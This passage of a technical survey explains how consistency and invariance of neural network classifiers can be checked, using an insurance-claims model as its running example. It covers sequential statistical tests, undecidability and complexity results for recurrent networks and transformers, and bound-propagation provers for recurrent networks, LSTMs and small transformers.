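means that two independent runs agree with probability above 0.85. HyperPCTL\* also allows nested temporal operators and functions such as division, so it can express conditional probabilities.

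To decide whether such a formula holds, they use a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It continues to draw samples until the evidence is strong enough. For the formula above, it could work as follows:

1. Choose an indifference region around the threshold, say from 0.83 to 0.87. The test assumes that the true probability of agreement lies outside it. Also choose the acceptable error rates, say 1% in each direction.
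2. Run the model once on each claim and compare the verdicts.
3. Update a running total that measures how much better 0.87 explains the results than 0.83. An agreement adds ln(0.87/0.83) ≈ 0.047, and a disagreement adds ln(0.13/0.17) ≈ −0.268.
4. Stop and accept the formula if the total exceeds ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Stop and reject it if the total falls below −4.6. Otherwise return to step 2.

If every pair agrees, the test accepts after 98 pairs. For the model with 0.95 on both claims, which agrees with itself in 90.5% of pairs, the test needs about 270 pairs on average. A model that disagrees every time fails after 18 pairs.

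If the true probability lies inside the indifference region, the error rates no longer hold. A narrower region reduces this risk but requires more samples, and the width can't be zero because the test would then compare two identical hypotheses. The test can therefore show that two probabilities are close, but not that they are exactly equal.

Testing the difference between P(◇ covered) for the two claims requires a two-dimensional version of the test. It counts the "covered" verdicts for each claim separately and estimates the two probabilities as a point (p, q). The acceptable points form a band around the line p = q, and the indifference region is a strip along each edge of the band. If the estimate lies clearly inside the band, the test finds the point beyond the strip that best explains the data. It accepts once the data fit the inside of the band sufficiently better than they fit that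 point.

Wang and colleagues applied their tests to four problems in computer security. The table shows the range of averages across different settings.

| System | Result | Samples | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to a chat server | Response time leaks information about a secret key | 370–6,200 | 0.5–11 s |
| Program with 20 to 100 parallel threads | Output leaks a secret bit | 650–7,600 | 0.5–7 s |
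| Protocol for anonymous payments with 100 or 1,000 participants | Probabilities agree within the tolerance | 280–1,100 | 0.1–3 s |
| Memory cache that replaces entries at random | Meets the performance requirement | 110–11,000 | 0.1–29 s |

They ran each of the 32 settings 100 times with error rates of 1%. In 30 settings, all 100 runs gave the right answer, and in the other two, 98 and 99 runs did. When they made the indifference region ten times narrower, the test needed about six to ten times as many samples.

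The chain for the program with 100 threads has at least 100! ≈ 10¹⁵⁸ states, far more than the 10⁵⁰ token sequences, yet a few hundred samples were enough in the easier setting. The number of samples needed depends on the probabilities and the chosen tolerance, not on the number of states. The approach is therefore promising for language models, though each sample requires the model to generate a full response.

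Anyone who copies the formulas should check which probabilities the tolerance applies to. In the program with parallel threads, a coin flip sets the secret bit, and the formula compares the probability of "if the bit is 0, the output is 0" with that of "if the bit is 1, the output is 1". Each statement is automatically true in the half of runs where the bit has the other value, so the two probabilities differ by only half as much as the corresponding conditional probabilities. An insurer who chooses between the two claims by coin flip would have to halve the tolerance or use conditional probabilities.

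*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) replaced the sequential test with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities. On simulated robots moving around a grid, the Bayesian test needed fewer samples than the sequential test at the same confidence. For formulas without nested probabilities, it also doesn't need to assume that the true value lies outside an indifference region. Another alternative is to fix the number of samples in advance and report a confidence interval.

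### A checker for language model outputs

There seems to be no published work that applies HyperPCTL or HyperPCTL\* to a language model. The closest is LLMCHECKER, a tool that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built for ordinary PCTL. It makes the chain small enough to check by leaving out unlikely tokens:

1. The user supplies a prompt, a maximum number L of new tokens, and a function that assigns a number to each text. One such function counts male and female terms.
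2. At each state, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, but never more than k tokens.
3. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state that stands for all other continuations.
4. After L steps, it passes the chain to Storm, an existing program for checking Markov chains, which computes the probability of the property.

One experiment used the prompt "The player won because" with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5. For Mistral-7B, the probability of reaching a text with a male leaning was 0.0365, and the probability for a female leaning was 0.0030. The chain for the male-leaning probability had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check, for only five tokens of output.

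Gross and colleagues also compared prompts, replacing "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock". The probability of male terms was considerably higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". This comparison is relational, but they checked each prompt separately and then compared the results, rather than checking a single formula that relates two prompts.

The figures are exact for the reduced chain but not for the model. At α = 0.8, up to 20% of the probability can go to the terminal state at each step, or more if the limit of k tokens applies first. Over five steps, the kept texts may have a total probability of only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The 0.0365 for Mistral is therefore a lower bound, and the true value could be as high as 0.7 if most of the discarded texts contained male terms. That is unlikely, but the check doesn't rule it out. A result of zero means only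 that none of the kept texts has the property. Adding the discarded probability to the result gives an upper bound, so the true value is guaranteed to lie between the two bounds.

Even a mild cut can change the result. For Gemma-2B with α = 0.9 and two new tokens, lowering k from 32,000 to 9 reduced the number of states from 9,637 to 499 and the probability of a male leaning from 0.005 to 0.004.

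The tool may also discard more probability for one prompt than for the other, which can distort comparisons between them. If the model spreads its probability over more continuations after "contestant" than after "athlete", the tool covers less of that probability, which could lower the result for "contestant" even if both prompts lead to male terms equally often.

Nothing is missing if the deployed system samples only from these tokens. Many systems limit sampling this way, using settings called top-p and top-k that correspond to α and k. These systems then rescale the kept probabilities to sum to 1. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but decided against it, to stay close to the model's original probabilities. For a system with matching settings, a rescaled chain would give the exact probability for the first L tokens, apart from rounding.

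## Checking whether a complete proof is possible

An insurer would like a proof that covers every claim anyone could submit, however long. Ideally, a program would take the model and the requirement, always finish, and correctly report whether the requirement holds. Such a program would be both sound and complete. Researchers have proved that it can't exist for several kinds of network, and that for others it would need an impractical amount of time or memory.

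Most of these results concern networks that read a text and then answer "covered" or "not covered" at once, without random choices. We can say that a network accepts a text if it answers "covered". Two questions about such networks are standard:

- Emptiness: does the network reject every text?
- Equivalence: do two networks accept exactly the same texts?

Emptiness is a special case of equivalence, because a network rejects every text if it is equivalent to one that always answers "not covered". An insurer has little use for the answer to either question, but a short argument connects both to consistency.

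### From emptiness to invariance

Take any network N and build a larger network M that reads a flag as well as a text w:

M accepts (flag, w) ⇔ the flag is set and N accepts w

The flag can be any detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as whether the claimant is called Harris or Novak, or whether the claim mentions rain. M rejects every text if the flag is not set, and gives the same answers as N if it is. The flag therefore never changes M's answer exactly when N accepts nothing, so a program that decides whether M is invariant to the flag also decides whether N is empty. If no program can decide emptiness for a class of networks, none can decide invariance for that class either.

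This argument works only if the class contains M whenever it contains N. Networks in the class must be able to detect the flag and remember it until the end, process the rest of the text as N would, and combine the two results with a logical AND. A recurrent network needs one extra hidden unit g, which becomes 1 when the network reads the flag and stays at 1. If N accepts when its score s, between 0 and 1, is at least ½, then M can accept when s + g − 1 ≥ ½. When g = 0, the left side is at most 0. A transformer can look up the flag with attention and combine the two results, a and b, by computing max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. If the software deletes the claimant's name before the network receives the claim, no network can detect this flag, and invariance to the name is easy to prove.

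The reverse reduction, from invariance to emptiness, often works too. It uses two side-by-side copies of M, as in k-safety, one with the flag and one without. If the class contains a network that combines the copies and accepts when they disagree, M is invariant exactly when this network accepts no input. Deciding invariance is then no harder than deciding emptiness for a network about twice the size of M.

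### Recurrent networks with exact numbers

Bollig's proof that emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks assumes that they compute with exact fractions. It starts from a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Each card in a set has one string of 0s and 1s at the top and another at the bottom. The player has unlimited copies of each card and must lay some of them in a row so that the top and the bottom read the same. Here is a set with two cards:

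| Card | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 101 |
| b | 11 | 1 |

Laying card a and then card b gives 1011 on both the top and the bottom. No algorithm can decide for every set of cards whether there is a solution.

A recurrent network can read the cards as tokens. It stores the top and the bottom as two numbers p₁ and p₂, which both start at 0. Appending a digit u changes the number p to

(p + u) / 2

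After card a, the two numbers are 0.25 and 0.625. After card b, both are 0.8125. If every string on the cards starts with 1, which the proof can arrange, different strings always give different numbers. The network then computes

s = ½ (p₁ + 1 − p₂)

which is ½ exactly when the top and the bottom match. To turn this into a test with a threshold, the proof uses s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of ¼ only at s = ½. The network therefore accepts a text exactly when the text is a solution to the puzzle, and a program that decided emptiness would also decide which puzzles have solutions. Bollig constructs the network through probabilistic automata, machines that move at random between a fixed number of states. The hidden units store the probability of each state.

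If a network accepts some text, a program that tries all texts in order of length will eventually find it. If the network accepts none, the search never ends. Similarly, a program can always find an inconsistency that exists, but no program can confirm consistency in every case where it holds.

The proof needs numbers that gain a binary digit for every digit on the cards, whereas real hardware rounds them. But undecidability doesn't require that much precision. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks whose new state is a linear function of the old one, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length (on the order of 20 bits for a million tokens). In their proof, the text describes a run of a simple machine with two counters, and the network tracks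 the counters and checks that every step is legal. A counter can't exceed the number of steps, so a few bits are enough to store it.

### Transformers

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves a similar result for transformer encoders, which read the whole text and produce one answer. In the proof, the text describes a triangle of tiles, with each row one tile longer than the last. Attention heads look up each tile's neighbours, and the network accepts if all neighbouring tiles match and the first and last tiles are the required ones. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a triangle exists. The result also holds when precision grows logarithmically.

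Their assumptions differ from practice in several ways. The positional encoding contains the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i, and a small neural network helps compute the attention scores. Attention uses hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. It remained open whether softmax would give the same result.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, settled this for softmax with an even simpler network. It has two attention layers and no positional encoding, and every position can attend to every other. Their proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists.

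The network counts letters. Take the equation x² − 2y² = 1, and let x be the number of a's in the text and y the number of b's. For the text "aaabb" and an end marker, which make six positions, the computation goes as follows:

1. The first layer averages over all positions and obtains the share of each symbol: 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.
2. Each position that contains an a keeps the value 3/6, and all others set it to 0. The second layer averages again and obtains (3 · 3/6) / 6 = 9/36, which is x² divided by 36. The same steps give 4/36 for b and 1/36 for the end marker.
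3. The network computes 9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0 and accepts.

The model accepts exactly the texts whose letter counts solve the equation, so deciding whether it accepts any text would mean deciding whether the equation has a solution. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones. The result does not hold for one layer. The averages are a special case of softmax attention in which all scores are equal.

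These networks ignore word order, so their answers can't depend on the order of the policy documents. They can still detect a flag, because they can count it like any other token. Of the four requirements on the claims model, the one about document order would therefore hold by design, but no algorithm could decide for every such network whether the other three hold.

Undecidability also limits what tests can establish. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study C-RASP, a simple programming language for counting and comparing tokens that is closely related to transformers. For any given program size, there is a length N such that any two programs of that size that behave differently do so on some text of at most N tokens. But N grows faster than any computable function of the size, so an insurer has no computable formula for how long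 the test claims must be before longer ones need no testing.

Networks that write out reasoning before they answer are no easier to analyze. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that this intermediate text makes transformers strictly more powerful.

### Limiting the length or the precision

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe unlimited input length as a useful abstraction, since real models have a fixed limit, such as 256,000 tokens. Any limit leaves finitely many texts, so a program can in principle try them all. Storing each number in a fixed number of bits, as computers do, also makes emptiness decidable for the networks in the table below.

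Complexity theory measures how the required time or memory grows with the size of the problem's description, here the network and any length limit. The relevant classes, in order of increasing difficulty, are:

- NP: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory.
- NEXPTIME: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time.
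- EXPSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with an exponential amount of memory.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The table shows how difficult it is to decide whether a network accepts at least one text.

| Network | Restriction | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder | Length limit, in unary | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
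| Transformer encoder | Length limit, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer encoder | Fixed number of bits, periodic positional encoding | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer encoder | Fixed number of bits, any positional encoding | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| State space model | Length limit, in unary | NP-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
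| State space model with input-dependent updates | Constant number of bits | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

The first two rows cover the same networks and texts, and differ only in how we write the length limit. In unary, a limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 strokes, so the description is at least as long as the texts. In binary, it takes ten digits, and ten more digits make the texts about a thousand times longer. Running the network on even one text can then take time exponential in the length of the description. The unary version is more informative for an insurer that already processes claims of 1,000 tokens.

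Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, but nobody has proved that none exists, so showing that a problem is NP-complete doesn't prove that it takes exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Under a unary limit, an inconsistency is also quick to check once someone has found it, but consistency may have no comparably short proof.

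Emptiness is decidable for networks with a fixed number of bits, even though texts can have any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that attention in such a network can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if the network accepts a very long text, we can cut out a suitable piece and the network will still accept the rest. Any network that accepts some text therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the network's size, and a program needs to search only up to that length.

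A complete check is possible for a recurrent network for a simpler reason. The network retains only its hidden state, and there are finitely many hidden states. A program can start from the initial state, follow every possible token to the next state, and stop when it finds no new states. The network is empty if the program never reaches a state with the answer "covered". To check invariance, the program follows pairs of states, with one state for each version of the claim.

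This procedure always finishes, but rarely in a useful amount of time. D hidden units with k bits each have up to 2^(kD) states (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025, *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*). For 100 units of 16 bits, that is 2^1600, or about 4 · 10⁴⁸¹ states, and about 2 · 10⁹⁶³ pairs of states. The network may reach only a tiny fraction of them, but someone would have to prove that. A network with two units of four bits has only 256 states and 65,536 pairs, which a laptop can check in moments.

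### Small transformers whose shortest accepted text is enormous

Bergsträßer and colleagues examine transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, it takes either the leftmost or the rightmost. They prove that emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for these networks, even if all numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits. Any program that correctly decides either problem therefore needs exponential memory for some networks, and this doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

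The reason is that a small network can insist on an extremely long text. In their introductory example, the network accepts only texts of the form

0000a# 0001b# 0010c# … 1111b#

without the spaces. Each block contains a four-digit binary number, a letter and a separator. From each separator, the network attends to the most recent earlier one and checks that the number has increased by one. It also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111. Every accepted text must then have 16 blocks, or 96 symbols. With N digits instead of four, the text needs 2^N blocks, while the network grows only moderately.

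The full construction uses these binary numbers as addresses. Each row has 2^N cells, addressed from 00…0 to 11…1, and the next row starts again at 00…0. To find the cell directly above, the network scores each earlier cell by how many digits of its address match the current cell's. Only cells in the same column match every digit, and the rightmost of these is the one in the previous row. This lets the network compare each cell with its neighbours to the side and above.

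This is enough to check that each row follows correctly from the one before, so the rows can record the steps of a machine. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that writes a binary number made of 2^N zeros and keeps adding one until every digit is 1. This takes at least 2^(2^N) steps, and the text must record them all. For N = 10, the shortest accepted text has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

If we add a flag to this network, the result is inconsistent, but no test on texts of realistic length can reveal the inconsistency. Translating the network into a simpler kind of machine doesn't help either, because an equivalent recurrent network can be exponentially larger than the transformer, and an equivalent finite automaton, which has an explicit list of states, can be doubly exponentially larger.

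### What the theorems leave open

An inconsistency that first appears after 10³⁰⁸ symbols will never affect a claimant. A guarantee for claims of up to 300 tokens avoids this problem, though there are still far too many such claims to test them all. The hardness results also don't apply to a short list of variants of one claim, since the insurer can run the model on each variant.

Undecidability means that no single program gives the right answer for every network in a class, but a particular network may still be easy to check. For instance, if the weights that carry information about the flag are all zero, the network is obviously invariant to the flag. The networks in these proofs are built by hand to encode puzzles, and it isn't clear how often training produces anything similar. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax transformers to recognize texts in which the number of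 b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's. For k from 1 to 5, accuracy was at least 99% on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000. Training can approximate the kind of counting that the proof uses, but a network that errs on a few percent of texts doesn't solve equations exactly. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn their compact constructions.

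The theorems also don't rule out incomplete methods, as Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note. A sound but incomplete prover is useful if it works on the networks and claims that matter to the insurer. Such provers exist for recurrent networks and small transformers. If a statistical certificate is enough, sampling avoids the search.

Restricting the design can make a complete proof easier. If every layer of a transformer with unique hard attention looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties by taking the leftmost, deciding whether the network accepts any input is in NEXPTIME, whereas taking the rightmost leaves the problem EXPSPACE-hard. Softmax transformers with fixed precision throughout are also more limited. Yang and colleagues prove that a text of at most exponential length can tell apart any two that behave differently, though some pairs require a text that long. Both restricted designs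 correspond to a logic that can express "this occurred earlier" but not "this was the most recent one", and the doubly exponential construction depends on finding the most recent cell in a column.

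## Proving relational properties of recurrent networks and small transformers

A sound but incomplete prover may succeed on a particular network even where no program can decide every case. For recurrent networks and small transformers, most such provers use bound propagation. They start from a set of inputs, such as a region around the embedding of one word, and compute a range for every number in the network, ending with the output. If the whole output range lies on the "covered" side of the threshold, every input in the set gets that answer.

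### Two steps by hand

A recurrent network applies the same formula at every token. A prover can therefore unroll it, which means writing out one copy of the network per token and feeding each copy's hidden state into the next. Take a network with two hidden units, a and b, which both start at 0:

aₜ = ReLU(aₜ₋₁ − bₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

bₜ = ReLU(xₜ + 1)

ReLU(v) is v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, each token is a single number. Suppose the first token can be any number from −0.5 to 0.5, the second is always 2, and the network outputs "covered" if a₂ is above 0.9.

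After the first token, a₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and b₁ between 0.5 and 1.5. At the second token, interval arithmetic combines the smallest a₁ with the largest b₁ and vice versa:

a₂ ∈ [0 − 1.5 + 2, 0.5 − 0.5 + 2] = [0.5, 2]

The lower end is below 0.9, so the proof fails. But no token can produce that value, because a₁ = 0 requires x₁ ≤ 0 and b₁ = 1.5 requires x₁ = 0.5. The true range of a₂ is [1, 1.5], so the answer is always "covered".

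Linear bounds reduce this error by expressing each unit in terms of the input. Here b₁ is exactly x₁ + 1. The function a₁ = ReLU(x₁) has a bend at zero, so the prover encloses it between two lines:

0.5x₁ ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.25

Substituting the lower line gives a₂ ≥ 0.5x₁ − (x₁ + 1) + 2 = 1 − 0.5x₁, which is at least 0.75. This bound is closer to the true minimum of 1 but still not enough for a proof.

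Such errors can compound over many steps. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example without any ReLU. The state is a point in the plane. Each step rotates it by 45 degrees, shrinks its distance from the origin to 85%, and adds half the input to each coordinate. If the inputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the state never gets further than 0.047 from the origin. But intervals describe a box with sides parallel to the axes, so each rotated box has to be enclosed in a larger one. The half-width r of the box therefore grows to 1.2r + 0.005 at each step. It is 0.011 after two steps and 227 after 50.

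### Comparing two runs

Suppose the first tokens of two claims can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 but differ from each other by at most 0.1. If we bound each run separately, the intervals for a₂ allow the runs to differ by as much as 1.5, and even the exact range of a₂ allows a difference of 0.5.

A better method carries the difference Δ between the runs through the network. Additions and subtractions apply to differences directly. ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the difference after ReLU lies between 0 and the difference before it. In the example, Δa₁ and Δb₁ are both between −0.1 and 0.1, so Δa₂ = Δa₁ − Δb₁ is between −0.2 and 0.2, although the true maximum change is 0.1. If a₂ is above 1.1 for the original claim, it stays above 0.9 for the changed claim, which gets the same answer.

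*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use dependencies between runs throughout the network, but only for feed-forward networks, which have no memory.

### Provers for recurrent networks

The main provers for recurrent networks analyze one run at a time. They prove that all inputs in a small region around a given input get the same answer, which is a relational guarantee only for pairs of inputs within that region.

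Unrolling a recurrent network for 100 tokens makes it 100 times larger, and the time for an exact proof can grow exponentially with size. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling by looking for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose a unit computes hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), every input is between −3 and 3, and we want to prove that h stays below 16 for five steps. The statement "after t steps, h is at most 3t" is true at the start, when h = 0. If it is true after t steps, it is also true after t + 1, because the next value is at most 3t + 3 = 3(t + 1). After five steps, h is therefore at most 15.

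Their program guesses the slope, here 3, and uses an existing prover to check the guess on a single copy of the network. It tries a larger slope if the statement isn't an invariant, and a smaller one if the statement is an invariant but too weak to prove the property. On one small network, this took 2.5 seconds for 180 steps, while a tool based on unrolling hadn't finished after 24 hours. The bound keeps growing with t even if the hidden state doesn't, so fewer proofs succeed for longer sequences. Each proof also holds only up to a number of steps chosen in advance.

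Many recurrent networks have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the state and so control what the network keeps. The best-known design is the LSTM. It computes products such as sigmoid(x) · tanh(y), whose graph is a curved surface that a prover has to enclose between two planes. PROVER, a tool by Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, does this in three steps:

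1. It samples points on the surface and fits a plane as closely as possible below them.
2. It computes how far the surface dips below this plane between the samples, and lowers the plane by that amount. This makes the bound sound. The upper plane works the same way.
3. It repeats this for different parts of the surface to get five candidate planes, then searches for the mixture that helps the proof most.

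The planes that fit best locally don't always give the best final bound. In a small example by Ryou and colleagues, the best-fitting planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the right answer's lead over the wrong one, so they couldn't prove that the lead was positive. The mixture proved it by raising the bound to 0.01.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compared their own prover with PROVER on an LSTM that reads seven strips of an image, where every input number may change by up to 0.01. PROVER succeeded on 63 of 100 images. Their own prover succeeded on 82 with linear bounds alone, and on 84 when it also split ranges into smaller cases.

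| Prover | Task | Network | Steps | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues | Recognize a speaker | About 220 neurons, with 2 to 8 memory units in each recurrent layer | 2–20 | 67% of 2,850 cases |
| Ryou and colleagues | Recognize a digit from strips of an image | LSTM with 32 units | 4 | 91% |
| Ryou and colleagues | Same | Same | 7 | 63% |
| Shi, Jin and colleagues | Same | Same | 7 | 84% |

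The speaker test was narrow because the inputs didn't change over time and each proof ruled out only the second most likely speaker. PROVER also handled larger networks, including one for motion sensors with four layers of 256 units. For a network that recognizes 35 spoken words, it succeeded on 46% of recordings, with noise of at most a hundred-thousandth of the loudest point in the recording.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, concentrate the splitting on the units and time steps that matter most. In the two-step example, the remaining error comes from a₁, because its input can be negative or positive. Splitting at zero gives two cases:

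- If x₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = x₁ and a₂ = x₁ − (x₁ + 1) + 2 = 1.
- If x₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 − x₁, which is between 1 and 1.5.

Both cases are above 0.9, so the proof is complete. But k splits can produce 2ᵏ cases. Lin and Hong therefore estimate how strongly each unit at each time step influences the output, keep the top five candidates, and split the earliest first, because an early error passes through every later step.

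They tested networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on images presented as sequences of 8 to 32 steps and on pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. For each of 50 inputs, they increased the allowed change until plain linear bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could complete the proof. For ReLU networks with 64 units, splitting succeeded on 32 of 50 images at 8 steps but only 12 at 32 steps. For pen strokes of 45 steps, it succeeded on 3 of 50. These figures measure the gain over plain bounds, not the overall success rate.

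An insurance claim can easily have several hundred tokens. Xie and Alanwar tested more relevant networks, which classify film reviews, and let one token's embedding vary. In the gated networks, intervals proved nothing when this token was 128 or more positions before the end. Linear bounds were still useful at a distance of 64, but each took almost three minutes to compute.

### Contraction and inputs of any length

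A recurrent network is contracting if any two different hidden states move closer together whenever both runs read the same token. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between the states by at most ρ, which is below 1. Suppose also that the two claims' tokens differ by at most δ at each position, and that this adds at most Lδ to the distance. If both runs start in the same state, the distance after t tokens satisfies

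dₜ ≤ ρdₜ₋₁ + Lδ ≤ Lδ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = Lδ / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.1 after one token, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three. It never exceeds 0.5, however long the claim is. If the final score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it changes by at most 1 in total, so the answer stays the same for any claim whose score is more than 1 above the threshold.

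If each step can instead enlarge the distance by a factor of 1.05, a difference of 0.1 can grow to about 1.15 over 50 steps. If each of the 50 tokens adds another 0.1, the bound is about 21.

The formula compares the claims token by token, so it doesn't directly cover an added sentence, which shifts every later token. Contraction still limits the effect, because both runs read the same text after the sentence about rain. If that sentence moved the state by a distance D, the distance between the two states after k more tokens is at most ρᵏD. For ρ = 0.8 and k = 20, this bound is about 1.2% of D.

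Contraction also makes the network lose relevant facts. If two claims differ only in whether the cellar was locked, and 20 identical tokens follow, the network's states for them are at most 1.2% as far apart as they were before those tokens. With ρ = 0.999, the network can retain up to 37% of a difference over 1,000 tokens, but the bound for the reworded claim rises from 0.5 to 100. The reduction from emptiness to invariance also needed a unit that switches to 1 at a flag and stays there, and a contracting network can't contain one.

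Ordinary training doesn't ensure contraction. In *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) restrict the weights to a set in which every network is stable. For any weights in this set, the effect of the starting state fades exponentially, and the change in outputs caused by a change in inputs is bounded. The set includes all stable linear systems.

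How much such a restriction limits expressiveness also depends on how we measure distance. In Xie and Alanwar's rotating example, the straight-line distance between two states shrinks to 85% of its previous value at each step, but the largest difference in any coordinate can grow by a factor of 1.2. A method that requires the largest coordinate difference to shrink would exclude this network. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out that fixing the measure in advance, as an earlier method did, reduces what the models can express. Revay and colleagues therefore let training adjust the measure together with the weights. This allows more networks, but all of them still lose old information.

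*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) proves contraction for another family of models, which have to solve an equation at every step. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) remove the need to solve this equation, which makes training and use up to ten times faster with similar performance. They tested the models on control problems and image classification, not language.

Xie and Alanwar obtain guarantees that hold for text of unlimited length, for language classifiers with simpler memory. Each number in the state follows hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + u, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is fixed and u is known to within ±r, the bound on the error in h converges to r / (1 − a), which is again the contraction bound. In models such as Mamba, the network computes a from the text, so a is also known only to within a range, and the bound has an extra term.

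The researchers certified small two-layer models that read a film review after any number of copies of a block of text, with words in both the block and the review replaced by near-synonyms. One type of model reached 84% accuracy, and the certificate covered 72% of the reviews. But when about 4,000 neutral words followed the review, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the review on the model's output. An insurer couldn't use such a model if the theft amendment came 4,000 words before the end. The method also failed on every review when the preceding text could contain any of eight words in any order.

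### Why attention loosens the bounds

In an ordinary network layer, the prover multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, it has to multiply two uncertain numbers, because both the query q and the key k depend on the text. If both lie between 0 and 1, two simple linear upper bounds on the product are

qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k

At q = 1 and k = 0, the true product is 0, but the first bound gives 1. The second bound is off by the same amount at q = 0 and k = 1. The smaller of q and k would be at least as tight a bound at every point, but it is only piecewise linear, so a linear prover can't propagate it efficiently.

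Softmax adds two further errors. Suppose there are two tokens whose attention scores both lie between −1 and 1. The weight of the first is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), which ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. If the prover bounds the numerator and denominator separately, it gets a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Even with the exact range for each weight, the prover may ignore that they sum to 1. If both tokens have the value 1, the output is always 1, but separate ranges allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76. The network then multiplies these weights by values that are also uncertain, and the next layer starts from the widened ranges.

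Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bounds on products by mixing the two planes. In the example, the mixture is

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk

which is sound for every α between 0 and 1. CrownBaF, the earlier method they compare with, always uses α = 0. Their best version searches for the α that most helps the proof, separately for each product. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) works on tighter bounds for softmax, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is another recent attempt to certify attention.

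### How large the verified transformers are

Liu and colleagues tested ten transformers that classify the sentiment of sentences. The largest had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each test, one word's vector could move by up to ε, and the prover looked for the largest ε at which it could prove the answer stayed the same. With six layers, their method proved values of ε up to 3.6 times as large as CrownBaF did. With one layer, the two methods differed little, because the looseness in CrownBaF's bounds accumulates across layers.

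Shi, Jin and colleagues verified transformers with one or two layers on images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They left out images that a simpler prover could verify and those for which an attack found a wrong answer. Of the 300 images left across four networks, their prover verified 22 without splitting and 242 with it.

Current language models are far larger. The six-layer transformer has roughly 9 million weights, not counting the word vectors. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, has 8 billion, almost 900 times as many. Longer inputs add to the problem because attention multiplies the numbers in each token's query by those in the keys of the tokens it attends to. For a 20-token sentence, the six-layer model computes about 200,000 such products per layer. For a claim and policy totalling 10,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B computes about 2 · 10¹¹ per layer, and it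 has 32 layers in which the bounds can widen.

These provers also cover a narrower range of changes than the insurer cares about. Moving one word's vector can't represent adding a sentence about rain or putting the amendment first. It could represent a change of name only if the region around "Anna" included "Jamal", and the surname would need its own region.

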